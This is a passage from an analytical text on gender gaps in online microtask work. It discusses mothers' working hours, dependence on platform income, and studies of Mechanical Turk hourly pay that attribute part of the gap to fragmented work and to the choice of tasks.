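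Some of this contrast probably arises because the French figure includes mothers with children of any age. A two-year-old may be asleep by eight, when a ten-year-old still wants company or help with homework. The amount of work also matters, because a mother who works twenty hours a week will have trouble fitting them all into nursery hours. Most of FouleFactory's users, judging by their low earnings, worked much less than that.

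Clients' time zones could be another reason. When it is 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. in New York, it is 6:30 p.m. to 2:30 a.m. in India in summer, so an Indian worker who wants tasks as soon as American clients post them has to work in the evening and at night. FouleFactory's clients and workers were all in France, so a mother could find new tasks while her children were at school. But Berg and colleagues write that long and unusual hours were similar across regions. If time zones were the main cause, Americans working for American clients should have worked at night much less often than Indians.

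A shortage of tasks affects workers in every time zone. In the 2017 survey, 90 percent of women and 86 percent of men wanted more microtask work. When asked why they were not doing more, 58 percent of all workers said there were not enough tasks, another 17 percent said too few paid well, and only 12 percent said they had no time. One worker on Clickworker complained of having to keep checking the site because a delay of seconds could mean missing a task.

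Choosing one's own hours is less useful under these conditions. A mother who is free from one to three in the afternoon may find nothing worth doing then, and the good tasks may appear at nine in the evening. Berg and colleagues mention both the supply of tasks and workers' other commitments as reasons for evening and night work, but do not measure how much each contributed. The 65 percent figure therefore does not establish whether mothers worked in the evening because their children were asleep or because tasks were available.

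Surveys of people who do microtasks also leave out mothers who tried the work and gave up, or never started. The COLLEEM survey covered internet users in general, so it can show who takes part. Among people living with a partner, having children was associated with more platform work for men and less for women. For single, divorced and widowed people, children seemed to make no difference. Rodríguez-Modroño and colleagues conclude that mothers in couples are still the main carers and that platforms do not remove this obstacle to work.

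Their conclusion is plausible, but the comparison covers all platform work, so fathers who deliver food after their main job could account for the whole result, even if mothers were as likely as other women to do microtasks at home. The researchers also write that children reduce the time women can spend on platforms and the income they earn there, but their published breakdown by parenthood covers only participation.

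The mothers who remain in crowdwork may be the ones it suits. In Latin America, 48 percent of women said their platform hours fitted their family commitments very well, and only 4 percent said they fitted badly.

### Measuring dependence on the income

Income dependence is the extent to which a worker needs platform earnings to cover basic living costs. In 2017, the ILO asked workers whether microtask work was their main source of income, and 32 percent said yes. But 48 percent had no other paid work, and another 8 percent had a second job that paid less than the platforms did, so 56 percent got most of their own earnings from microtasks.

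The two figures differ by 24 percentage points, most likely because of partners' wages. Suppose Anna earns $200 a month, all of it from microtasks, and her husband earns $3,000. She may well answer that the platform isn't her main source of income, because his salary pays the rent. The question doesn't specify whether "income" means her own or the household's.

Among workers who called microtasks their main source of income, their earnings from microtasks made up 59 percent of household income, and a partner or other household member contributed 22 percent. For the other workers, microtask earnings made up 37 percent. One in five of all respondents lived in a household that could not cover its basic needs, and 42 percent lived in one without enough savings to replace a month's income. Berg and colleagues do not break these figures down by sex.

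A smaller survey for the German union IG Metall came closer to the definition by asking whether people needed the money for basic needs. Two thirds of its Mechanical Turk respondents said they did. But the survey had only 22 to 50 respondents on each platform, too few to compare women and men.

How much a given sum matters also depends on what other work pays locally. A Venezuelan in the ILO survey wrote that an engineer father and a teacher mother together earned about $85 a month. A few dollars a day is pocket money in France but can exceed a professional salary in Venezuela. Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues compared 220 workers in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela, surveyed in 2021 and 2022, with 477 in Brazil, surveyed in 2023. Many of the workers were well educated, but the researchers link the work to economic hardship and informal employment in all three countries, to different degrees.

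Viana Braz, Tubaro and Casilli (2024) recruited the Brazilian respondents for *Microwork in Brazil* from Microworkers because the platform offers many types of task. These studies show hardship better than a single question about main income does. Arancibia and colleagues provide the most useful Latin American figures for comparing women's and men's dependence on the income.

### Are women more numerous where the money is only a supplement?

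*Demographics of Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2010) reports a survey of 1,000 people on the site in February 2010, shortly after Amazon began paying Indian workers in rupees. Almost half lived in the United States and about a third in India. Women clearly outnumbered men among the Americans, but most of the Indians were men. Ipeirotis suggested that this difference came from how much workers depended on the income. Most Americans used the site for extra money, and it suited parents at home and people with too little other work, who are more often women. More of the Indians were men because more of them relied on the site as a primary or significant source of income.

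The survey gives the idea only limited support. According to *ethics and tactics*, an article that draws on the same data, 25 percent of the Indian respondents and 13 percent of the Americans called Mechanical Turk their primary source of income. Even if all of these respondents were men, and women made up the same share of the remaining workers in both countries, the difference would be too small to produce a male majority in India. If 60 percent of the American workers were women, about 52 percent of the Indian workers would be women too.

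Ipeirotis's category of "significant" income is broader than primary income and may account for more of the difference. But Indian women may also have had less access to a computer, known less English, or had families who disapproved of paid work. Comparing two countries cannot separate these explanations.

Later American data fit the idea poorly. The Pew Research Center found that US workers on Mechanical Turk were split almost evenly between women and men, although many still did not rely on the site as their primary income. In the ILO surveys, the share of Mechanical Turk workers who called it their main source of income changed little between 2015 and 2017, but men's share of respondents rose in both the United States and India. Something other than income dependence must have caused that rise, perhaps only a difference in who answered the surveys.

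The five platforms in the 2017 survey fit the pattern better. Microtasks were more often the main source of income on Mechanical Turk and CrowdFlower, where most workers were men, than on Clickworker and Prolific, where the numbers of men and women were balanced. Microworkers is the exception because men outnumbered women there even though relatively few workers lived mainly on the work.

The clearest support comes from the COLLEEM data, which Rodríguez-Modroño and colleagues used to sort platform workers by how much they worked and earned. Women made up 45 percent of those who had only tried platform work or did it irregularly, but about 30 percent of those for whom it was the main work. The data exaggerate this contrast for microtask work in two ways. The main-work group includes full-time drivers and couriers, who are mostly men. It also includes only people who earned more than half their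 income from platforms and worked a minimum number of hours, so a mother who lived entirely on a few hours of microtasks would not qualify.

In Latin America, platform work was the main source of income for 49.4 percent of women. The ILO (2025) reported that it was not the main source for 52 percent of all respondents, which implies that it was the main source for about 47 percent of men. Arancibia and colleagues write that women rely on platforms more, but a difference of two or three points in a sample of this size could easily be due to chance. Women and men were about equally likely to live mainly on this income, contrary to what Ipeirotis's suggestion implies.

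His suggestion therefore fits some places and periods but is not a general rule. It probably fits best where women who stay at home have partners who earn enough. A woman with the same reasons for working at home would depend on the money if her partner earned too little or she had no partner.

Longer hours do not always go with greater dependence on the income, either. Among Latin Americans who worked only on platforms and were not looking for other work, the median woman completed 25 tasks a month and the median man 60, yet the women earned more per week. The women may have been choosing longer or better-paid jobs, and many may have been freelancers, so the result is weak evidence about microtasks in particular. It does show that people who complete few tasks are not necessarily working for pocket money.

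### Needing the money and having no other suitable job

A worker may depend on a platform because she needs the money for rent and food, or because it is the only paid work she can combine with looking after someone. Many women probably depend on it for both reasons, but either can occur without the other.

In the Latin American survey, having no other paid work and relying mainly on platform income did not always go together. About 45 percent of the women had no other paid work, but for one in four of these, or about 11 percent of all women surveyed, platform pay was not the main source of income. Another 42 percent had a full-time job elsewhere, and one in five of these, or about 8 percent of all women surveyed, earned their main income on platforms. This last group could evidently hold another job, but it paid them less than the platform did.

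Having no other job doesn't prove that care duties rule one out, and slightly more than half of the Latin American women who worked only on platforms were looking for other work. The reasons people gave for doing microtasks are better evidence. In the worldwide survey, 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men said their main reason was that they could only work from home. Among Indian workers on Mechanical Turk, the shares were 21 and 10 percent. In France, where respondents could pick three reasons, the shares of women and men were almost equal.

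A quarter of those who could only work from home gave health problems as the reason. Rani reports that 26 percent of the women and 15 percent of the men had a current physical or mental health condition, so illness may explain some of the difference between the sexes. The workers' histories suggest that care matters a great deal too. Before they began microtask work, 30 percent of the women had been looking after a child, a disabled person or an elderly relative, compared with 10 percent of the men.

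In Latin America, 16 percent of women and 9 percent of men named family responsibilities as a main reason for working on platforms. Arancibia and colleagues found that, among people who did not want more work outside the platforms, women most often said domestic commitments left no time for it, while men most often said they already earned enough. Almost all the women (96 percent) wanted more hours on the platforms, so most of them lacked enough suitable paid work, whether or not they were short of money.

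Childcare costs can leave someone without alternatives even if she is not poor. One American on Prolific, the main carer for her children, told the ILO that wages from a job outside the home would only cover childcare. Suppose the job pays $15 an hour and childcare costs $14. She keeps $1 for each hour she works, before travel and tax. Microtasks at $3 an hour, done while the children are asleep, would leave her better off, even though the pay is less than half the US federal minimum wage. If her husband's salary covers every bill, her income dependence is low. But her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will accept a task, may also be low, because the best alternative use of her time pays so little.

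## How does interrupted work lower hourly pay?

A worker who is often interrupted completes fewer tasks per hour of recorded working time because she works more slowly after a break than in the middle of a long run. In the Mechanical Turk logs, women took longer breaks than men and did fewer tasks in a row. These differences account for about half of the gender gap in hourly pay. Childcare is a plausible reason for them, but the evidence for this is weaker. Over a whole month, women and men earned about the same.

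### From a survey to the logs

Abi Adams and Janine Berg (2017) proposed this explanation in *When Home Affects Pay*, a survey of Mechanical Turk workers in which women and men reported completing similar numbers of tasks but women earned less per hour. *The Gender Pay Gap in the Platform Economy* (Abendroth, 2020) summarizes their reasoning that people with fragmented working time take longer over their tasks and therefore earn less, and that mothers often have to work this way. One respondent wrote that she could help her disabled husband when he needed her and still bring in money. Another liked being able to stop a task if the baby started coughing. Both saw this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably was, but each stop may also have slowed their work.

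Few people could remember how long they paused between tasks. Adams (now Adams-Prassl) and three colleagues therefore used the plug-in records from 2015 to 2017, which show when each worker accepted and submitted each task.

The records did not include the workers' sex, so Adams-Prassl and colleagues inferred it from first names. They counted someone as a woman if her name was at least ten times as common among women as among men in the 1990 US census, and applied the same rule to men. This gave them 936 women and 869 men out of 2,683 workers. These 1,805 people had completed 1.6 million tasks, about two thirds of the total. The rule left out anyone called Alex, people who had signed up under joke names such as "cupcake", and many workers with South Asian names.

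Of the 711 workers who later answered a questionnaire, only 25 gave a sex different from the one inferred from their name. Misclassifying workers makes the two groups look more alike than they are, so the true pay gap is, if anything, slightly larger than the measured one.

### Similar tasks, different speeds

The women's tasks paid 10.3 cents on average and the men's 10.9 cents. Women did slightly more transcription and men slightly more research tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Women completed 272 tasks a month and men 257, so women were not short of practice either. (Litman and colleagues, using different records from the same platform, did find that women took lower-paid tasks.)

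Women worked more slowly than men, taking an average of 2.25 minutes per task compared with 1.95, a difference of 18 seconds. Dividing the average reward by the average time gives about $2.75 an hour for women and $3.35 for men, or 18 percent less for women.

Adams-Prassl and colleagues report much higher averages, $6.17 an hour for women and $7.97 for men. They calculate an hourly rate for each task and then average the rates, so very quick tasks have a large influence. Five cents for ten seconds' work counts as $18 an hour, even if the worker then spends a minute looking for the next task. By either method, women earned roughly a fifth less than men.

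The 18-second difference could by itself be due to chance, because some tasks take a few seconds and others half an hour, which makes small differences in speed hard to detect. But among tasks of the same type and reward, done by workers with the same experience, women were slower by a margin that is unlikely to be due to chance.

The figure of 20 percent also gives every task equal weight, so someone who did 10,000 tasks counts a hundred times as much as someone who did 100. In a 2020 version of the study, Adams-Prassl and colleagues also calculated one hourly rate per worker, weighted workers equally, and found a gap of only about 10 percent. A good part of the 20 percent gap must therefore come from the busiest workers, and the gap between the typical woman and the typical man was probably smaller.

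### What a break costs

When a worker submitted a batch task, Mechanical Turk immediately showed her the next one from the same batch, so she didn't have to search the list or read new instructions. Workers in earlier research said that batches let them "get into a rhythm", and many preferred long batches even when each task paid little.

A worker who gets up to see to a child may forget small details of the task and need a few attempts to get back up to speed. Other workers may also finish the batch while she is away, so she has to find another one and learn how it works.

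An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a worker does 60 tasks at ten cents each. The first ten tasks of every sitting take her 3 minutes each, and any later ones take 1.8 minutes. As long as each sitting contains at least ten tasks,

working time in minutes = 108 + 12 × number of sittings

Sixty tasks would take 108 minutes at full speed. Each sitting adds 12 minutes because ten of its tasks take 1.2 minutes longer each.

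| Sittings | Tasks per sitting | Working time | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 2 h | $3.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 h 12 min | $2.73 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 h 24 min | $2.50 |
| 6 | 10 | 3 h | $2.00 |

She earns $6 in every case, but she earns a third less per hour with six sittings than with one. Breaks don't count as working time, so it makes no difference whether they last fifteen minutes or three hours. Nobody has treated her unfairly, and a man who worked in the same pattern would be just as fast.

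The actual effect on the pay gap was much smaller than a third, because men also took breaks and many women worked in long runs. On average, their patterns differed far less than one sitting differs from six.

### Measuring the effect of breaks

Adams-Prassl and colleagues measure the pay gap in log points, a unit for proportional differences. They take the natural logarithm of each hourly rate, average the logarithms separately for women and men, and subtract one average from the other. This keeps a few tasks with very high hourly rates from dominating the result. A gap of 0.10 log points means that women earned about 10 percent less. For larger gaps, the percentage is further below the log-point figure. A gap of 0.177 log points means that women earned 16 percent less, since e^−0.177 is about 0.84.

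Allowing for reward, type of task and experience reduced the raw gap only from 0.202 to 0.177 log points. Adams-Prassl and colleagues then also allowed for how the work was spread over time, mainly the length of the break before each task and the number of tasks the worker had already done in that session. In effect, they compared a woman and a man who were both on, say, their fortieth task after a pause of a few seconds. This roughly halved the gap, to 0.093 log points, or about 9 percent.

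These estimates are less precise than 1.6 million tasks might suggest, because the tasks come from only 1,805 people and each person's tasks resemble one another. The published significance levels imply that the 16 percent gap could be anywhere from 2 to 28 percent. The 9 percent gap that remains after accounting for breaks is not statistically significant, but the true figure could be anywhere from women earning 19 percent less to women earning 3 percent more. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the gap disappears.

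#### Dividing the credit between breaks and session length

Breaks and session position are hard to separate because any break of more than ten minutes starts a new session. In the 2020 version, controlling for breaks alone cut the gap by 0.048 log points, and controlling for session position alone cut it by 0.044. These add up to 0.092, but controlling for both, along with time of day and switching between batches, cut the gap by only 0.075, because the separate estimates partly count the same effect.

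Adams-Prassl and colleagues solve this with a Gelbach decomposition, whose result does not depend on which factor the researchers enter first. For each factor, the method multiplies the difference between women and men by how much the factor changes hourly pay when all the others stay the same. Suppose the share of tasks started after a long break was 10 percentage points higher for women than for men, and a long break lowered hourly pay by 0.5 log points. Long breaks would then contribute 0.05 log points to the gap. In their decomposition, breaks accounted for 26 percent of the gap and session position for 22 percent. The other two features of the work pattern added almost nothing on balance.

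#### Comparing workers with themselves

Adams-Prassl and colleagues use worker fixed effects to compare the tasks a worker did in long runs with the tasks the same worker did after stopping. This removes lasting differences between people, such as typing speed or an old computer. Without this step, breaks might appear to lower hourly pay only because people who take many of them are slower workers.

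The pattern held. In the 2020 version, the researchers sorted the breaks into ten equal groups by length. After a break from the sixth group, the same worker earned 30 percent less per hour than after one from the shortest group. After a break from the ninth group, she earned 68 percent less. Position in the session mattered too. Workers earned about 70 percent more per hour on tasks in the last of ten position groups than on tasks in the second. (The first group is a poor starting point, because it includes the tasks that open a session. Those follow a long break by definition, so their slowness already shows up in the figures for breaks.)

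Breaks reduced the hourly pay of women and men by similar amounts. Women lost more in total because their work was fragmented more often.

### Why batch tasks show a gap and surveys do not

If interruptions slow people down by breaking the rhythm of repeated work, they should matter much less for unit tasks such as surveys. Adams-Prassl and colleagues compared the two kinds of task and found these results, in log points.

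| | Gap for similar tasks | Gap after also allowing for work patterns |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.177 | 0.093 |
| Batch tasks | 0.180 | 0.094 |
| Unit tasks | 0.026 | 0.022 |

On unit tasks, women earned only 2 or 3 percent less than men, which could be due to chance. The logs contain just 34,000 of these tasks, but that is enough to make a gap of more than about 7 percent unlikely. Breaks and session position also affected hourly pay much less for unit tasks than for batch tasks.

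The comparison also weakens two other explanations: that women work more carefully and therefore more slowly, and that they pause mid-task while the timer is running. Both should apply to surveys as well, and pauses perhaps more so, because a child has more time to interrupt a task that lasts nearly seven minutes than one that lasts two.

However, a worker can choose when to start a survey. If she saves surveys for a quiet half-hour and labels images while the children are around, she will be interrupted less during surveys for reasons unrelated to rhythm. Interruptions would still lower her pay, but through the minutes she spends away from the screen while the timer runs. The difference between batch and unit tasks also falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it is good but not conclusive evidence.

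### Mothers and fathers

The logs don't show who was interrupting whom, so the researchers posted a questionnaire on Mechanical Turk in December 2017 and January 2018, paying $2.50 for about ten minutes, and linked the answers to the logs. The 711 workers who answered were more experienced than the other workers and did more surveys, but the gender pay gap among them was again about 20 percent.

On average, mothers completed 80 fewer tasks per work session than fathers, and their breaks between tasks were 1.33 minutes longer. The median differences were smaller (34 tasks and 0.6 minutes), so a minority of fathers with very long sessions must have raised the average. Among workers without children, women and men did not differ significantly on either measure.

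Adams-Prassl and colleagues found that, before any adjustments, mothers earned 29 percent less than fathers (a gap of 0.342 log points). Among workers without children, women earned 9 percent less than men (0.097 log points), but this gap was not statistically significant.

The study found no significant pay gap among childless workers, but their numbers were small, and the figures are compatible with childless women earning anything from 24 percent less than childless men to 9 percent more. To show that parenthood matters, the researchers need to show that the gap is larger among parents than among the childless. The test for this gives a p-value of about 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the adjustments. If parenthood made no difference to the pay gap, a difference at least this large would still turn up by chance in about one sample in ten, and researchers usually ask for one in twenty. The shares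 reported in the study imply that the sample had only about 115 fathers, so a few unusually fast ones could have affected the result considerably.

Mothers and fathers may also differ in ways that have little to do with interruptions. In the survey, 55 percent of men and 36 percent of women had a full-time job elsewhere, while 4 percent of men and 15 percent of women described themselves as homemakers. Controlling for employment, age, education and health barely changed the pay gap between mothers and fathers, which came to 0.326 log points. But with these controls, the contrast with childless workers was even weaker, with a p-value of about 0.20.

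Work patterns, including the breaks visible in the logs, explained less than half of the pay gap between mothers and fathers, even though interruptions should matter most for parents. After adjustment for tasks and work patterns, mothers still earned 18 percent less than fathers, a statistically significant difference.

#### Younger children and reported interruptions

The 2020 version also divided parents by the age of their children. If interruptions lower pay, mothers of small children should lose the most, because small children need attention at unpredictable moments. The gap was largest among parents with a child of five or under. In that group, women earned roughly 40 percent less than men before adjustments. The direction of this result fits the explanation, but its size is very uncertain because only about 20 percent of each sex, perhaps 80 mothers and 55 fathers, had a child that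 young.

Workers' own accounts also suggest that care and interruptions affected women more than men. About 25 percent of women and 15 percent of men said it was extremely important that a task was easy to do alongside caring responsibilities. Family or care was a very common reason for abandoning tasks for 8 percent of women and 4 percent of men. Most workers of either sex did not say this of interruptions, but 12 percent of women and 8 percent of men did.

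Workers who reported often abandoning tasks because of interruptions earned about 8 to 10 percent less per hour than others, even after Adams-Prassl and colleagues controlled for breaks, session position, age, education and health. This suggests that the logs don't capture the full effect of interruptions. It also supports the childcare explanation better than the gap between mothers and fathers does on its own, because it concerns interruptions themselves, and mothers and fathers differ in many other ways. However, the survey doesn't establish that children were the usual cause of the interruptions, which could also have been deliveries or phone calls.

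### Other explanations for the same records

A good batch could produce both long sessions and fast work. Two batches of image ratings might both pay ten cents per image, but take 30 seconds per image in the first and three minutes in the second. A worker might then do 100 tasks from the first batch and give up on the second after five. Her longest runs would have the highest hourly pay, even if she never got any faster. Worker fixed effects do not solve this problem, because they remove differences between people, not between batches. The calculations also control for the reward and the broad type of task, but that does not help here because both are the same in the two batches.

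In the 2020 figures, the same worker earned about 12 percent less per hour on tasks from the same batch as the previous task than on tasks from a different batch, with breaks and session position held constant. This adds to the doubt, because workers should earn more on same-batch tasks if repetition makes them faster. Workers may switch batches mainly when they spot something better, which would explain the result. If so, hourly pay depends partly on finding good batches, and rhythm accounts for less of the benefit of long sessions than the main figures suggest.

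Interruptions could lower a mother's hourly pay by making her miss the best batches while she is away from the screen. Her low pay would then come from having worse work available, and an uninterrupted hour would help only if good batches appeared during it. Comparing women and men on the same batch, task by task, would go a long way towards showing whether this explains why women earn less.

The drop in hourly pay after long breaks also may be too large for lost rhythm to explain. Earning 68 percent less per hour on the same kind of task means taking about three times as long. Someone who has lost her rhythm might need three minutes for a two-minute task, but she is unlikely to need six. It is more likely that she was reading unfamiliar instructions, or had accepted the task and then left the screen again, perhaps because a child still needed attention.

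If the second possibility is true, part of the measured pay gap comes from childcare time that the timer counted as work. The lack of a gap on surveys suggests that this does not explain the whole gap, but the method cannot correct for it because the logs do not record what happens between accepting a task and submitting it.

Recorded times are also too long when workers accept several tasks at once. When Adams-Prassl and colleagues excluded all overlapping tasks, about 15 percent of the total, the pay gap for similar tasks fell by almost a third, from 0.177 to 0.122 log points. The smaller gap was only of borderline statistical significance. Some of the original gap therefore seems to come from how overlapping tasks are timed. However, work patterns explained more of the remaining gap. Allowing for them reduced it from 0.122 to 0.036 log points, or from about 11 percent to about 4 percent.

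The researchers could not test whether women worked at less favourable times of day. The plug-in recorded the time at its own server, so a task stamped 9 p.m. could have been done at 6 p.m. in California or 9 p.m. in New York. If mothers did more of their work late at night, when they were tired or few good tasks were left, some of the effect on their pay may be included in the figures for breaks and session length.

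Workers who rush can also do worse work. The formula for effective hourly pay uses the posted reward and does not subtract rejected tasks, so a worker who rushed and had many tasks rejected would appear better paid than she was. Because the logs do not measure quality, the researchers used the length of answers to the open questions in their survey as a rough substitute, and found no significant difference between women and men. This is weak evidence that the quality of their work was similar, because long answers are not necessarily careful and writing about one's own work is very different from labelling images.

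The basic finding holds despite these objections. Women's working time was more fragmented than men's, and workers of both sexes earned less per hour after breaks. It is still unclear how much of the loss comes from slower work, how much from pauses while the timer was running, and how much from missing good batches.

### A comparison from Germany

In one other study, Abendroth looked for the same pattern on a different microtask platform and did not find it. She used a survey of German workers from November and December 2018, which included 178 people on a platform for tagging pictures and sorting data. She expected mothers to do fewer tasks per hour than fathers and therefore to earn less. Mothers earned 4 percent less per hour than fathers, but the difference was far too small to be significant in a sample of this size, and mothers did more tasks per hour than the other groups.

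The German figures have a very large margin of error. They are compatible with mothers earning anywhere from 37 percent less than fathers, a larger gap than the American one, to 46 percent more. Hourly pay was calculated from the earnings people remembered and the hours they thought they had worked. A mother who forgets to count time she spent half-working in front of the television will therefore seem to have earned more per hour than she did. The survey also reached all its respondents within three and a half hours, so it included only people who were on the platform that day.

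Abendroth also studied 176 people on a platform for writing and translation, where single jobs are longer and more skilled. Fathers there earned significantly more than mothers, but men without children earned about as little as mothers did. Those men had no children to interrupt them, so something other than interruptions must have put fathers ahead. Fathers had been on the platform longest, and more of them had regular work elsewhere. Their lead shrank slightly when Abendroth allowed for experience, speed and similar factors, but most of it remained unexplained.

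The German study therefore cannot refute the American one, but it is a reason not to assume that mothers are slower on every platform. If tasks come in small numbers and disappear quickly, nobody gets a long run of them, so workers have little rhythm to lose when they are interrupted.

### Lower hourly pay, similar monthly earnings

Women on Mechanical Turk earned $41 a month on average and men $38. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the figures are compatible with women earning from $3 less to $10 more than men. Adams-Prassl and colleagues point out that women made up for their lower hourly pay by working longer.

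A woman who earns 20 percent less per hour than a man has to work 25 percent longer to earn the same amount. To make $40 a month, he would need ten hours at $4.00 an hour, and she would need twelve and a half at $3.20. Someone who looked only at their monthly earnings would conclude that they were equally well off. Comparisons between platforms can therefore differ depending on whether they use hourly or monthly figures. On FouleFactory, where women and men reported similar weekly hours, a 20 percent gap in hourly pay would have left women with less money at the end of the month.

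Women and men had equal monthly earnings, and women completed slightly more microtasks. This also limits the interruption explanation, because women should have completed fewer tasks if children had left them too little time for the work. But the published monthly figures cover all women and all men, so mothers may have done fewer tasks than fathers while childless women did more.

The extra two and a half hours in the example may understate the time involved, because effective hourly pay leaves out the gaps between tasks. Mothers' breaks were on average 1.33 minutes longer than fathers', which adds up to about six hours a month for someone who does 270 tasks. A mother who spends that time giving her child lunch would have had to do so anyway, and the platform has let her earn something around it. But if she spends it looking for another batch because the last one ran out while she was away,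 she is doing unpaid work.

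## Do women also accept lower-paid tasks?

On Mechanical Turk, women who took part in academic research chose tasks with advertised hourly pay about 6 percent lower than that of the tasks men chose. This was true of women with and without children, so interruptions at home are unlikely to be the whole reason women earned less. But the difference in task choice seems to account for only about a quarter of the hourly earnings gap between these women and men. On freelancing sites, where workers set their own prices, the price women ask for matters much more.

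### Nearly 5 million research tasks

Litman and colleagues took their records from CloudResearch, a company whose software academics use to run studies on Mechanical Turk. Several of the researchers work with the company. For each study, the software stores the payment and duration the requester stated. It also records what workers report about themselves, including their sex, so the researchers did not have to infer sex from first names, as Adams-Prassl and colleagues did.

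The researchers analysed 4.9 million tasks that 12,312 women and 9,959 men completed between January 2016 and June 2017. Women did 206 tasks each on average and men 241. Most tasks were surveys or sorting exercises of 10 to 15 minutes, with titles such as "A study about public opinion attitudes". The researchers counted only tasks that the requester had approved and paid for.

Women earned 60 cents an hour (10.5 percent) less than men. Litman and colleagues' article gives $5.70 an hour as the average for all workers. Rosenzweig, Moss and Litman, two of whom also worked on that article, give $5.70 as the average for men and $5.10 for women. Their figures fit the percentage better, since 60 cents is 10.5 percent of $5.70.

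### Splitting the 60 cents

To find out where the 60 cents came from, the researchers compared women and men who were more and more alike.

| Women and men compared on tasks with | Women earned less per hour by |
|---|---|
| no adjustment | 60 cents |
| the same advertised hourly pay | 46 cents |
| the same advertised pay, by workers with the same measured traits | 32 cents |

The first adjustment removes 14 cents, which Litman and colleagues attribute to women choosing tasks with lower advertised pay. The second removes another 14 cents by adjusting for race, age, marital status, number of children, the number of tasks a worker had done, the topic of the study and how early the worker accepted the study. The researchers attribute the remaining 32 cents to women working more slowly, but they did not measure speed directly. They report this remainder as 57 percent of the gap, although 32 cents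 is 53 percent of the 60-cent gap.

The 14 cents for task choice may look too low, because the tasks women chose advertised 28 cents an hour less than the tasks men chose. The reason is that advertised pay predicts actual pay poorly. In a regression like this one,

reduction in the gap = difference in advertised pay × extra actual pay per extra advertised dollar

Since 14 is half of 28, an extra dollar of advertised pay must have brought only about 50 cents of extra actual pay. Requesters have to guess how long a survey will take, and if they guess too low, the survey looks better paid than it is. A worker who chooses surveys with the highest advertised rates will get many of these.

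If workers judged tasks only by the listing, 14 cents is a fair estimate of what women lost by choosing lower-paid tasks. But some workers also learn which surveys take less time than stated, perhaps because they have done others by the same requester. Suppose two surveys each pay $1 and are listed at ten minutes, but one takes six. Both advertise $6 an hour, but the shorter one works out to $10. If men were better at finding such surveys, the resulting pay gap would be counted in the 32 cents that Litman and colleagues attribute to speed.

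In the published breakdown, women's choice of lower-paying tasks accounts for only 14 cents of the 60-cent gap in actual pay. A later CloudResearch article nevertheless calls this choice the main explanation for the gap. That is true of the gap in advertised pay, almost by definition.

### What "actual pay" means

Litman and colleagues describe their measure of actual pay inconsistently. In the introduction, they write that they used the time workers actually took. In the methods section, they write that they used the duration the requester posted, which they also use to define advertised pay. In the discussion, they write that they could not directly measure how fast people worked, because workers can accept several tasks and leave them in a queue.

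The second description cannot be right, because actual pay averaged $5.70 an hour and advertised pay averaged $4.88, so the two measures are not the same. The difference also suggests that people usually finished tasks in less time than the requester had stated.

Rosenzweig and colleagues calculated earnings from average completion times, without allowing for people who had several tasks open at once. It is unclear whose times they averaged. If they used one average for everyone who took a given survey, a fast man and a slow woman would have the same hourly pay for it, so the 32-cent gap would have to come from which surveys people took, not from how fast they worked. If they used each worker's own times, the gap could also reflect workers' speed and the time tasks spent in their queues. The second reading is more likely because the paper's discussion section mentions queues.

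Even then, attributing the remaining pay gap to speed is a guess. Litman and colleagues suggest that women may work more carefully, or that men are faster because they have more experience. The analysis already adjusts for the number of tasks a worker had done, so experience can explain little of the 32 cents unless that number measures it poorly. Women may also have paused more often during surveys.

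### Who chose lower-paid tasks

Advertised pay avoids all these problems. The table shows its average per hour for several groups. (Some gaps differ by a cent from the difference between the averages because of rounding.)

| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | $4.59 | $4.87 | 28 cents |
| Never married | $4.66 | $4.97 | 30 cents |
| Married | $4.57 | $4.74 | 16 cents |
| No children | $4.68 | $4.94 | 26 cents |
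| One or two children | $4.53 | $4.74 | 21 cents |
| Three or more children | $4.49 | $4.67 | 18 cents |
| Aged 18 to 29 | $4.63 | $4.95 | 31 cents |
| Aged 50 to 59 | $4.51 | $4.65 | 14 cents |
| Household income under $20,000 | $4.67 | $4.96 | 28 cents |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | $4.47 | $4.74 | 27 cents |

The overall gap was 28 cents, or 5.8 percent, and it was still 21 cents when the researchers compared workers with similar traits. The gap was larger among single people than married people, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. It was also somewhat larger among people without children than among parents, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The safe conclusion is that mothers did not account for the gap.

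Parents of both sexes chose lower-paid tasks than people without children. Women with one or two children chose tasks that advertised 15 cents an hour less than those chosen by childless women, and for men the difference was larger, at 20 cents. Parents were probably older on average, and older workers chose lower-paid tasks, so age rather than having children may explain the difference.

Litman and colleagues write that the gap appeared in all of the roughly 90 groups they examined, but their figures contain one apparent exception. Among workers aged 60 and over, women chose tasks that advertised $4.43 an hour and men $4.30, yet the researchers list this as a gap of 13 cents in men's favour. Either one of the averages is a misprint or older women chose tasks with higher advertised pay than older men did.

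The gap also appeared at every hour of the day and every day of the week. This matters because Adams-Prassl and colleagues could not test whether women worked at worse times. If mothers got poor tasks only because they worked late, after others had taken the good ones, women and men working at the same hour should have had similar advertised pay.

Women and men also chose similar kinds of study. The researchers sorted the tasks by the words in their titles into groups such as games, consumer surveys and studies of decision-making. Men did between 46.6 and 50.2 percent of the tasks in each group, close to their share of all tasks, but women chose lower-paid tasks than men in every group. The pay gap ranged from 11 cents for tasks called "short survey" to 36 cents for those called "short study".

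Women did not choose short tasks more often than men did, even though people with only a few free minutes at a time might be expected to prefer them. Tasks with a stated duration of up to five minutes made up 23 percent of the tasks women did and 24 percent of those men did. These tasks also had the highest advertised pay, $6.47 an hour for women and $6.77 for men, compared with less than $4 an hour for tasks of more than an hour. A preference for short tasks would therefore have raised women's advertised pay.

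Among both women and men, more experienced workers chose better-paid tasks. The gap was 27 cents among workers who had done up to 100 tasks and 18 cents among those who had done more than 1,000. The most experienced women chose tasks that advertised $5.16 an hour, slightly more than the average for men who had done between 101 and 500. Workers may have learned to find better tasks, or those who found only poor ones may have given up. Men did 43 percent of their tasks as highly experienced workers, compared with 33 percent for women. This difference explains part of the overall gap but not the gaps between equally experienced women and men.

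### Would women work for less?

Litman and colleagues suggest that women have a lower reservation wage than men and therefore accept tasks that men would refuse. Because requesters fix the payment in advance, a worker's reservation wage can affect only which surveys she takes, not what a given survey pays.

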